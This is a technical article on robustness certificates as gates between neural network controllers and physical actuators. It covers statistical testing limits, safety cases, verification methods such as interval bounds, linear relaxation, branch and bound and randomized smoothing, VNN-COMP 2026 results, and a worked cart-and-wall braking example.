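# Robustness certificates as gates on neural network commands to physical actuators

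## Neural networks that command actuators, and what a safety case must show

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training fits to data. Engineers increasingly use neural networks to compute commands for actuators such as brakes, motors, valves and control surfaces, through which a machine acts on the physical world. Because a wrong command can wreck equipment or kill someone, some designs put a gate between the network and the actuator to pass, replace or block each command. A robustness certificate is a proof that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tested. It can help justify passing a command, but it covers only the network's mathematical function and does not by itself show that the machine is safe.

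### The control loop

A digital controller works in a cycle. A sensor measures some property of the plant, the physical system under control, such as a vehicle, an aircraft or a reactor. Software uses this reading, and often earlier ones, to estimate the plant's state, such as its position and speed. The network computes a command from this estimate. The actuator carries out the command, usually holding it until the next one arrives. The plant responds, and the sensor measures again. The time from one cycle to the next is the sampling period. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes 10 to 100 cycles per second as not unusual.

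Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a review from the European particle physics laboratory, write the loop as three equations:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), t)  
y(t) = h(x(t), t)  
u(t) = κ(r(t), y(t), t)

Here x is the state of the plant, y the measurement, r the target value and u the command, all at time step t. The function f stands for the physics of the plant, h for the sensor and κ for the controller, including any state estimation. A neural network can replace κ. It then receives y rather than x, so sensor errors pass directly into the command. The command affects the next state and measurement, so an error at one step can grow or die out over later steps.

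Model predictive control, a common alternative to a neural network, uses a model of the plant to search at each step for the best commands that respect the constraints. It satisfies those constraints by construction, provided that the model is right. A network can learn to imitate such an optimiser, or can learn from recorded or simulated data when nobody has a good physical model. Fink and colleagues report that engineers at CERN have tried imitation on a cooling tower and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the steering of a particle beam. In robotics, *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes vision-language-action models, which go further by mapping camera images and a verbal instruction directly to robot motion. One of them, OpenVLA, implements a κ with 7 billion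 parameters, which no engineer could write by hand.

When a neural network issues the commands, the constraints no longer hold by construction. Small changes in the input, from an attacker or from sensor noise, can cause large, unexpected changes in the output. Training does not reliably fix this, because serious physical failures are rare and the training data contain few of them. Kim and colleagues therefore want physical limits enforced outside the model, where commands reach the hardware.

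### The limits of statistical testing

The most direct way to find out whether a machine is safe is to run it for a long time and count the accidents. How long is long enough? Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, answered this for autonomous cars. Let F be the probability of a failure in any one mile, so that R = 1 − F is the probability of a mile without one. The chance of driving n miles without failure is then Rⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is no higher than F, a tester needs Rⁿ to be no larger than 1 − C, which gives

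n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the year that the report uses. For that rate and 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles without a death. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that 95% confidence means that if the true rate were worse than the bound, a failure-free run of this length would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the car has a 95% probability of being safe. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the tester has to wait for about 96 deaths.

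In 2016 even the lower figure looked out of reach, because a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would have needed 12.5 years to get there. But Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For common kinds of crash, there is also evidence from outside the company. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles.

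However, Waymo still gives no separate result for deaths, because it considers the mileage too small for statistical significance. The miles also come from several releases of software and hardware, whereas the formula assumes one constant F. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) names software updates and changing surroundings as reasons why that assumption may fail. A fleet also collects this sort of evidence only after release. Waymo decides whether to release on other grounds and uses the crash data as a check afterwards.

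Aviation sets a far harder target. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour as an example for flight control. Butler and Finelli worked through a nearby case, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. If the software fails with constant probability p on each input and handles K inputs per second, the probability of at least one failure in t seconds is

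1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp).

At ten inputs per second, p must not exceed 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that limit, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. A test of one copy would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before the first failure, and a test of 10,000 copies for 114 years. Repairing faults as they appear does not make testing practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the fault history of one experimental program and calculated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone take about 340,000 years.

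Testing can show that some safety functions meet their reliability requirements. The software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had a requirement of 10⁻³ failures per demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, demonstrating this takes roughly 3,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible if the demands are realistic. Testing becomes impractical when the control loop runs fast and the tolerable accident rate is very low.

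Developers try to save effort by testing chosen scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, instead of waiting for them to occur. This finds faults, but Zhao and colleagues point out that covering every scenario on a list does not yield an accident probability, because coverage measures ignore how often each scenario occurs in service. A team could spend its time on faults that would each appear once in 5,000 years and overlook one that appears every five years. To get a probability, the team must know how often each scenario occurs and weight it accordingly.

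If engineers already have good reason to think that the failure rate is low, they need less testing to confirm it. Conservative Bayesian inference formalises this by starting from a limited prior belief, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻³, and using the least favourable probability distribution that fits this belief. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), strong prior confidence could reduce the test mileage required for autonomous vehicles to a feasible level. That confidence must come from something other than the same test miles. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) bases it on examination of the software and its development, which gives grounds for thinking that faults are rare and that the probability of failure is therefore low. A proof about a neural network can contribute to this prior confidence if the rest of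 the reasoning is sound.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The practice developed after industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion of 1988. The glossary entry *Safety Case* in the UK Ministry of Defence's safety standard calls for a compelling, comprehensible and valid argument.

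*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system. Evidence, such as test results or measurements, establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

*Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, uses a skyscraper to show why engineers accept such arguments in place of statistics. Engineers don't build many copies of a tower to measure how often it falls down. Suppose the claim is that the tower will stay standing in winds of up to 200 km/h. The evidence might be strength tests on the steel, a survey of the ground and wind-tunnel measurements on a model. The argument is then a calculation that the forces at 200 km/h stay below what the frame and foundations can bear. The case would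 fail if the calculation left out the way a tall building sways, even if the steel tests were flawless, or if the builder used different steel, even if the calculation was correct.

The claim in a safety case needs limits, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that it identify the version of the system and its model, the tasks, the operating conditions and the criteria for acceptable risk. The paper also warns against pooling evidence without checking whether the items depend on one another. This matters for certificates because, if ten thousand proofs about a network all rely on the same figure for one sensor's accuracy, an error in that figure undermines all of them.

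Chow and colleagues, who support safety cases, concede that the method lacks the scientific basis of statistical testing, since a safety case is judged by how far it convinces experts. Lee and colleagues observe that traditional cases rely on components that engineers designed to a precise specification, which a trained network often lacks. Like older components, a controller with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, so a proof about it remains true until someone changes the weights. Safety cases for learned components already exist, and *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) mentions one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that uses machine learning to protect pedestrians.

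Chow and colleagues describe the safety argument for a software-controlled machine as a chain. Its links include the software's specification, the physical properties of the sensors, actuators and surroundings, and assumptions about the people involved. Mathematical proof can establish some links, while others need measurement or expert judgement. A robustness certificate is evidence for one link.

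### Four meanings of "certificate"

The word "certificate" causes trouble in this field, because different groups of authors use it for different things.

In research on neural network verification, a robustness certificate is a proof that a network's output f(x) lies in a set of permitted outputs Y for every input x in a given set X. The set X usually contains all readings within some distance ε of a given reading. The proof treats the network as a function that runs once, and it does not model the physical system the network controls.

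In control theory, a certificate usually means a function of the plant's state that proves a property of the whole loop. A Lyapunov function, for instance, behaves like stored energy. If its value falls at every step until the plant reaches its goal, the plant must settle there. A barrier function has one sign at the permitted starting states and the opposite sign at the forbidden ones. If the plant's motion can never carry the function across zero, the plant never enters a forbidden state. Both functions can provide a closed-loop certificate, which is a proof about how the plant and network behave together over time. Fink and colleagues describe constructing valid functions for large nonlinear networks as an active research challenge.

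In the architecture of Chow and colleagues, a certificate is a packet of data that the main controller sends with each proposed action to a monitor, which acts as the gate. The packet contains cryptographically signed sensor readings and, where necessary, an interpretation of them. When a car drives through snow, for example, its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, picks up reflections from snowflakes as well as from real obstacles. The main controller does the difficult filtering and selects points that reached past the snow. The monitor only has to check that these points lie beyond the stopping distance and cover the lane ahead densely enough. The packet gives evidence about the road at that moment, which a proof about a network's outputs cannot provide.

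Finally, a certificate may be a regulator's decision to approve something, as when an aviation authority issues a type certificate for an aircraft design. Mathematical proofs may support that decision, but *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* notes that certifiers also want some guarantee in case the software does have faults. A record of failure-free flight tests can help to provide one. It is safest to use "certificate" alone only for the proof about a network's outputs and to give the other three their full names.

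### A cart and a wall

A small example makes it possible to follow the whole argument with numbers. A cart moves towards a wall at a known speed of 4 m/s. The controller updates its command every 0.1 s, and full braking slows the cart at 3 m/s². A range sensor reads the distance d to the wall, in metres. From this single reading a neural network computes an acceleration u, in m/s², where a positive value means speeding up towards the wall:

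u = 5·ReLU(d − 3) − 5·ReLU(d − 3.3)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is a standard building block of neural networks. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This network has only two such units, so a reader can check every step by hand, but it is built from the same kinds of parts as much larger networks. An accident occurs if the cart hits the wall. A gate between the network and the motor can either pass u or apply the brakes.

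Suppose the designer has a valid certificate for this network, which proves that u stays below a stated limit for every reading within ε of the current one. The proof does not account for the cart's speed, its brakes, the 0.1 s between commands or the wall. The safety case must therefore show what else has to be true for a command that passes the gate to be safe.

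## What a robustness certificate proves about a network

### Local robustness

A network is locally robust at an input if its output stays the same, or nearly the same, for all inputs close to that one. Classifiers and controllers need slightly different definitions. A classifier computes a score s(j, x) for each class j and picks the class with the highest score. If it picks class c at the input x, it is locally robust there within a distance ε when

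s(c, x′) − s(j, x′) > 0 for every other class j and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The label then cannot change anywhere in the perturbation set, the set of inputs that the certificate covers. A controller outputs a number, such as an acceleration, and almost any change in the input changes that number slightly. Its definition therefore sets limits a and b:

a ≤ f(x′) ≤ b for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

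Both definitions require some quantity to stay positive for every input in a set. For the controller, b − f(x′) and f(x′) − a must both stay positive, or positive or zero if the output may touch the limits. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, shows that many other properties of controllers, including stability over time, can take the same form.

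If the cart's reading is 3.3 m and ε = 0.1 m, the perturbation set runs from 3.2 to 3.4 m. In this example, the command must stay below 1.6 m/s². The network outputs 1.0 m/s² at 3.2 m and 1.5 m/s² at both 3.3 and 3.4 m. All three outputs are below the limit, but a certificate must also cover the infinitely many other readings in the set.

### Distance, norms and units

With a single reading, distance is the difference between two numbers. With several, the designer must choose a norm, a rule that combines the differences into one size. The ℓ∞ norm takes the largest difference, the ℓ1 norm adds up all the differences, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, every sensor may be off by the full ε at the same time. Under the ℓ1 norm, the errors may add up to at most ε, so if one sensor is off by ε, the others must be exact. For the same ε, the ℓ∞ set contains the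 other two, so a certificate for the ℓ∞ set also covers them.

The choice of norm matters a great deal for camera images, and a value of ε means little unless the norm is stated. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255 lets each number change by one brightness level. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 lets each number change by only a third of a level if the change is spread evenly, but it also lets a single number change by half its range if the others stay fixed.

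All the numbers in an image share one scale, whereas a robot's inputs may include positions, angles and torques. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave each input its own limit. They divide each difference by its limit εᵢ before taking the norm, and require the result to be at most 1. With the ℓ∞ norm this gives a box:

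|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every input i.

If the cart also measured its speed, the designer might allow errors of 0.1 m in position and 0.05 m/s in speed. A single ε of 0.1 for both would allow twice the intended speed error. Whether real sensor errors stay inside the box depends on the sensors and cannot be calculated from the network.

### Interval bounds

The simplest way to compute a certificate is to pass a range through the network one operation at a time. For the cart this takes four steps:

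d lies in [3.2, 3.4]  
d − 3 lies in [0.2, 0.4], so the first ReLU outputs a value in [0.2, 0.4]  
d − 3.3 lies in [−0.1, 0.1], so the second ReLU outputs a value in [0, 0.1]  
u lies in [5 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.1, 5 × 0.4 − 5 × 0] = [0.5, 2.0]

The true command cannot leave this range, but the upper end exceeds 1.6, so the calculation yields no certificate. The range is too wide because the last step treats the two ReLU outputs as unrelated. The command could reach 2.0 only if the first unit received a reading of 3.4 m while the second received 3.3 m or less. Both units receive the same reading, so this can't happen. In a deep network, this error occurs at every layer and accumulates.

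### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation avoids much of this loss by keeping d in the formula until the last step. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose that a unit's input z ranges from l to h. If h ≤ 0, the unit always outputs 0, and if l ≥ 0, it always outputs z, so in both cases one line describes it exactly. If l is negative and h positive, the unit is unstable, and the lines are

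αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The calculation then works backwards from the output. For an upper bound on u, the program replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight by its upper line and each ReLU that has a negative weight by its lower line. For a lower bound it does the opposite.

In the cart network, the first unit is stable and equals d − 3. The second is unstable, with l = −0.1 and h = 0.1, so its upper line is 0.5(d − 3.2). Everett and colleagues give the lower line the same slope as the upper one, which here means α = 0.5 and a lower line of 0.5(d − 3.3). Substituting these lines gives

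u ≤ 5(d − 3) − 2.5(d − 3.3) = 2.5d − 6.75, which is at most 1.75  
u ≥ 5(d − 3) − 2.5(d − 3.2) = 2.5d − 7, which is at least 1.0

The new range, [1.0, 1.75], is half as wide as the interval result, but 1.75 is still above the limit.

The slope α can be chosen freely, and the choice affects how tight the bound is. With α = 0 the upper bound is 2.0, no better than the interval bound. With α = 1 it is 5(d − 3) − 5(d − 3.3) = 1.5, which is exact. The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed by a group led from the University of Illinois, searches for good slopes automatically, and the α in its name refers to this search. In larger networks, even the best slopes usually leave a gap between the bound and the true maximum.

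For a deeper network, the program needs l and h for every hidden unit. It can get them by running the same backward calculation with each unit as the output. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, the basic operation of training.

### Branch and bound

If the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the perturbation set, bound each part separately and split again wherever the result is still inconclusive. This procedure is branch and bound. For the cart, the midpoint of the range happens to be 3.3 m, exactly where the second unit switches on:

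for d from 3.2 to 3.3, the second unit outputs 0, so u = 5(d − 3), which runs from 1.0 to 1.5  
for d from 3.3 to 3.4, both units are on, so u = 5(d − 3) − 5(d − 3.3) = 1.5

Neither half contains an unstable unit, so the results are exact. Together they give [1.0, 1.5], which proves that the command stays below 1.6. The split helps plain intervals much less. On the upper half they still give a maximum of 2.0, and lowering that to 1.6 would require pieces no wider than 0.02 m.

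With several inputs, the verifier must also choose which one to split. Li and colleagues describe two rules. The first splits the input with the widest range, so the choice depends on units, such as whether a distance is in metres or centimetres. The second multiplies each range by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound and splits the input with the largest product, which is the one that could affect the output most. They usually prefer the second rule, although it does not always help.

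A verifier can also split on the state of a unstable unit, with one branch for "off" and one for "on". This is often better for images, which have thousands of inputs. However, *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that such a split may not tighten the bounds if the program ignores the condition that defines the branch. The cart shows why. In the "off" branch, u = 5(d − 3), and over the full range from 3.2 to 3.4 this still reaches 2.0. The program has to use the fact that the unit is off only when d − 3.3 ≤ 0. It can do so with a multiplier β ≥ 0:

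u ≤ 5(d − 3) − β(d − 3.3).

In this branch the added term is never negative, so the inequality holds for every β. With β = 5, the right-hand side is 1.5 for every d. This β is the one in the name α,β-CROWN, a method that adjusts the α and β values together.

Branching can take a lot of computation because a network with n unstable units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of "on" and "off", which is more than a billion for n = 30. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how verifiers slow this growth by tightening the bounds after each split and discarding impossible branches. Graphics processors also help because they can bound tens of thousands of parts of the input set at once.

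### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never approves a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Interval bounds and a single pass of linear relaxation are sound but incomplete. On the cart, both failed to prove a limit that the network does respect. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because, after enough splits, the network is linear on every branch. But Everett and colleagues note that finding exact output bounds is NP-complete, and every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

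In practice, the user sets a time limit and may get the answer "unknown". According to Li and colleagues, the verifier usually searches for a counterexample with a gradient-based attack first, then computes bounds in a single pass, and starts splitting only if both are inconclusive. An "unknown" may mean that the property is false or that it is hard to prove, so a safety case cannot count it as a proof.

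Some programs that compete with verifiers are not sound. One of them, SobolBox, samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes and reports that a property holds if those it finds are within the limits. Its developer describes such results as high-confidence but unsound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that in this annual competition for verifiers, SobolBox gave 55 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave none.

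### Local certificates and proofs over a region

A local certificate covers the neighbourhood of one input. Developers can train a network so that such certificates exist for more inputs, but the training does not certify inputs nobody has checked. For that reason, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) rejects the common name "certified defense" for this kind of training. A controller that relies on local certificates needs a new one for every new reading.

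The same algorithms can instead prove a property over a whole region of inputs, once, before the machine goes into service. The cart network is small enough for the proof to cover every possible reading. Its output is 0 below 3 m, rises to 1.5 at 3.3 m and stays at 1.5 beyond that, so the command always lies between 0 and 1.5.

A well-known example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each takes five numbers about the positions and motion of two aircraft. One standard property requires that when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network never rates "clear of conflict" as the best advice. This property specifies what the output should be in a type of situation, whereas local robustness only compares the outputs at neighbouring points.

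Region proofs are harder for controllers that use a camera, because nobody can write down the set of all images of a runway. One approach puts a second network in front of the controller to generate the image. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes such a case, in which a controller steers a taxiing aircraft. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can cover this space, but the proof holds only for images that the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that these include the real camera images.

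### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a function can change:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L‖x′ − x‖.

Once L is known, a certificate takes almost no computation, because the output for any input within ε of x lies within Lε of f(x). The usual quick way to find a valid L is to bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. In the cart network, the first layer passes a change in d to both units at full size, and the second layer can turn that into a change 5 + 5 = 10 times as large. So L = 10, and the command for a reading within 0.1 m of 3.3 m lies in 1.5 ± 1.0, or [0.5, 2.5].

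This is worse than the interval result. The product of layers does not account for the two units partly cancelling each other, and the function's steepest slope is only 5. Even L = 5 gives [1.0, 2.0], because one constant, set by the steepest part of the function, applies in both directions, even though the function is flat above 3.3 m. With L = 5, the certificate for a limit of 1.6 at this reading extends only 0.02 m, although the command never exceeds 1.5 at any distance. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, likewise found that an earlier Lipschitz method for learned controllers gave loose bounds. Lipschitz bounds are most useful when a certificate must be ready within a fraction of a second and the limit is far from the network's command.

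### Randomized smoothing

The methods described so far need access to the network's weights. Randomized smoothing only needs to run the network many times, so it can work on networks far too large for branch and bound. It adds random noise to the input, usually Gaussian with standard deviation σ. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) defines the smoothed classifier as the one that picks the class the original network outputs most often under this noise.

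Small changes in the input barely alter the noisy inputs as a group, so they barely alter the vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned this idea into a tight guarantee for the ℓ2 norm. If the winning class has a probability of at least p under the noise, with p above one half, then the smoothed classifier keeps its label within the radius

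R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of test images against changes with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5. At the time no other certified method was feasible on ImageNet.

The guarantee differs from an ordinary certificate in two ways. First, it is statistical, because the program can't compute p exactly and has to estimate it from samples. Second, it applies to the smoothed network, not the original one.

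The cart example shows how much the second difference can matter. A controller outputs a number, so smoothing averages its outputs instead of taking a vote. At a reading of 3.3 m, the original network commands 1.5 m/s². With noise of σ = 0.2 m, the average command is about 1.13 m/s², because noisy readings below 3.3 m lower the command, while readings above it cannot raise it. A guarantee about the 1.13 m/s² command does not apply to a cart that still runs the original network.

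For an output whose range has width w, the average under Gaussian noise changes by at most w/(σ√(2π)) per unit of input. Here that is about 3.0 m/s² per metre, so within 0.1 m of the reading the average command stays in 1.13 ± 0.30. The controller must also allow for sampling error. Mu and colleagues use Hoeffding's bound, under which the average of M runs is off by no more than

w√(ln(2/δ)/(2M)),

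except with probability δ. For 1,000 runs and δ = 0.001, the error is at most 0.09 m/s². At ten commands per second, that δ would permit an average of up to 36 failed bounds an hour, which is far too many for a machine that can kill. A smaller δ is surprisingly cheap, however. To reach 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, the figure that Butler and Finelli derived for flight control, the cart would need about 4,500 runs per command instead of 1,000. The statistical element is therefore not the main obstacle, provided that the random samples really are independent. The larger cost is that the machine has to run the network thousands of times within each 0.1 s cycle and accept a blurred controller.

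Smoothing certificates have two further limits that matter for physical systems. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies only spherical (ℓ2) regions, so inputs in different units need variants that add different amounts of noise to different inputs. Mu and colleagues, who apply smoothing to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, certify the average total reward over a run, which can be high even if some runs end in a crash.

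### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, is the best guide to how current tools perform. An instance consists of one network, one property and a time limit. In July 2026, the organisers ran 13 tools on 3,373 instances in the main track, on rented cloud machines of equal cost. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025. It solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses an attack and linear relaxation without splitting, solved 46%.

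The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 instances. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances, but the organisers have since added benchmarks, so the difference between the two totals does not measure progress.

The results of α,β-CROWN on seven of the 2026 benchmarks, from Ladner and colleagues, show what makes a problem hard:

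| Benchmark | Parameters | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Taxiing aircraft controller | 203,000 | 900 s | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
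| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Verification tools can now handle small control networks easily. Early attempts on ACAS Xu took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them. That is fast enough to complete a proof before release, but too slow to compute a new one in every 0.1 s cycle.

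A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties concerned changes to only a few pixels. It failed on more than a third of the instances for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The transformer benchmark excludes easy cases, so the score is lower than it would be on typical inputs. Even the largest network in the competition is only about a fiftieth the size of the robot controller OpenVLA.

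The size of the perturbation set matters as much. On MetaRoom, a benchmark for robots that recognise objects indoors, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 instances. But the benchmark covers only tiny camera movements, for example 0.01 mm along one axis, which is far less than a robot's camera moves when the robot drives over a cable.

Networks trained for certification are easier to verify, but verifiers still leave some properties undecided. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six such image classifiers, with up to 1,000 seconds for each property. It left about 5% undecided overall and 14% for one network.

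The competition also gives evidence of the tools' reliability, because the organisers deduct points for incorrect answers, which include invalid counterexamples and false proofs. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer in the main track, NeuralSAT gave 94, and Vibecheck and PyRAT gave none. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and rely on other tools to expose mistakes. On the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark contains almost no instances with known counterexamples, and its designers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's score there is therefore weak evidence that its proofs are right, especially as it gave 10 incorrect answers elsewhere.

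Even the leading tools can contradict each other. On a benchmark of 50 instances about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. The 34 proofs and either tool's 17 counterexamples add up to 51, so α,β-CROWN proved at least one instance that another tool refuted. No tool lost points. To allow for rounding, the rules accept a counterexample that misses a real violation by up to 10⁻⁴ and do not count it against a proof, which would explain the overlap. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

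All these results concern a network on its own. Sasaki et al. point out in the 2026 report of ARCH-COMP, a complementary competition, that VNN-COMP focuses on open-loop properties, while their own category tests how a network and a physical system behave together.

### Robust does not mean correct

A network that ignores the cart's reading and always commands full acceleration, say 2 m/s², drives the cart into the wall at increasing speed. The network's weights are all zero except for a constant at the output. Because the command is the same for every reading, the network is still locally robust everywhere, for every ε and in every norm. Its Lipschitz constant is 0, the lowest possible, and interval bounds give its exact output immediately.

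In image classification, researchers guard against this by measuring certified accuracy, which Oikarinen and colleagues define as the percentage of test images that a network is guaranteed to classify correctly under any change up to a given size. A classifier that always answers "cat" scores 10% on CIFAR-10, a test set with ten equally common classes. Kaulen's networks reached 66% for changes of up to 2/255 per colour value and 35% for changes of up to 8/255. Their ordinary accuracy also fell, from 84% to 57%, when he trained them for the larger changes. This is a mild form of the same problem, because training a network not to react to its input can also make it miss differences that matter.

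Controllers have no such safeguard, because sensor readings don't come with a correct label. Everett and colleagues observe that one must judge an action by its effect on the system, and that some wrong actions are much worse than others. A good controller must also react strongly to some small changes in its input. The cart network lowers its command from 1.5 to 0 between 3.3 and 3.0 m, and requiring a constant command over that range would make it ignore the approaching wall.

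A lack of robustness does not always mean danger. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that if two actions are almost equally good, a small change in the input can make the controller switch between them without causing harm. For example, a car's controller may fail a robustness test in a situation where the car can safely pass an obstacle on either side.

A certificate's usefulness therefore depends on its limits. The constant network passes everywhere if the limits only require the command to stay within 0.1 m/s² of its value at the current reading, but it fails everywhere if they require the command to stay below 1.6 m/s². The original cart network passes the 1.6 m/s² limit, but it never outputs a negative number, so it never brakes, and a cart that relied on it alone would also hit the wall. The verifier accepts whatever limit the designer enters. To know whether 1.6 m/s² is right, the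 designer has to work out how far the cart travels before the next command and how much distance it then needs to stop.

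## From a certified network to a safe motion

### The distance that one command uses

The cart holds each command for 0.1 s. At speed v and acceleration u, it covers 0.1v + 0.005u metres in that time and reaches a speed of v + 0.1u. Full braking at 3 m/s² then takes another (v + 0.1u)²/6 metres. A command is therefore acceptable if

d ≥ 0.1v + 0.005u + (v + 0.1u)²/6,

where d is the true distance to the wall. At 4 m/s and 3.30 m, the condition holds for every u up to 1.65 m/s², so the designer's limit of 1.6 m/s² was about right.

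The network commands 1.5 m/s² at this distance, which is safe. But the safety case can use only the bound that a verifier has proved, and the three methods gave different bounds for the same network:

| Method | Proved bound on u | Distance required | Safe at 3.30 m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 2.0 m/s² | 3.350 m | Not proved |
| Linear relaxation | 1.75 m/s² | 3.314 m | Not proved |
| Branch and bound | 1.5 m/s² | 3.278 m | Proved |

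With either of the looser bounds, a designer would have to brake the cart when it could safely carry on. The tightest bound leaves a margin of 0.022 m, which has to cover everything left out of the calculation.

### Why limits on single commands do not limit the motion

Suppose the cart starts 6 m from the wall at 4 m/s, and the network always commands 1.5 m/s² until the cart is 3.3 m from the wall. Every command is within the 1.6 m/s² limit, but the cart keeps gaining speed. At 3.78 m from the wall it is moving at 4.76 m/s and needs all of the remaining distance to stop. At 3.3 m it is moving at 4.91 m/s and needs 4.02 m to stop, so a crash is unavoidable.

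The certificate remained true throughout. The limit of 1.6 m/s² suited a cart moving at 4 m/s, but the permitted commands changed its speed. A certificate for the network applies to each command separately, but position and speed depend on all earlier commands. A closed-loop certificate has to account for this dependence, which requires a model of the plant.

### Safe, recoverable and invariant sets

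The safe set contains the states in which no accident is occurring. For the cart, these are the states with d ≥ 0. A cart 2 m from the wall at 4 m/s is in the safe set, but it needs 2.67 m to stop. The recoverable set excludes such states. It contains only those from which the fallback, here full braking, can still prevent an accident:

d ≥ v²/6.

In these terms, a command is acceptable if the cart will still be in the recoverable set when the next command is due.

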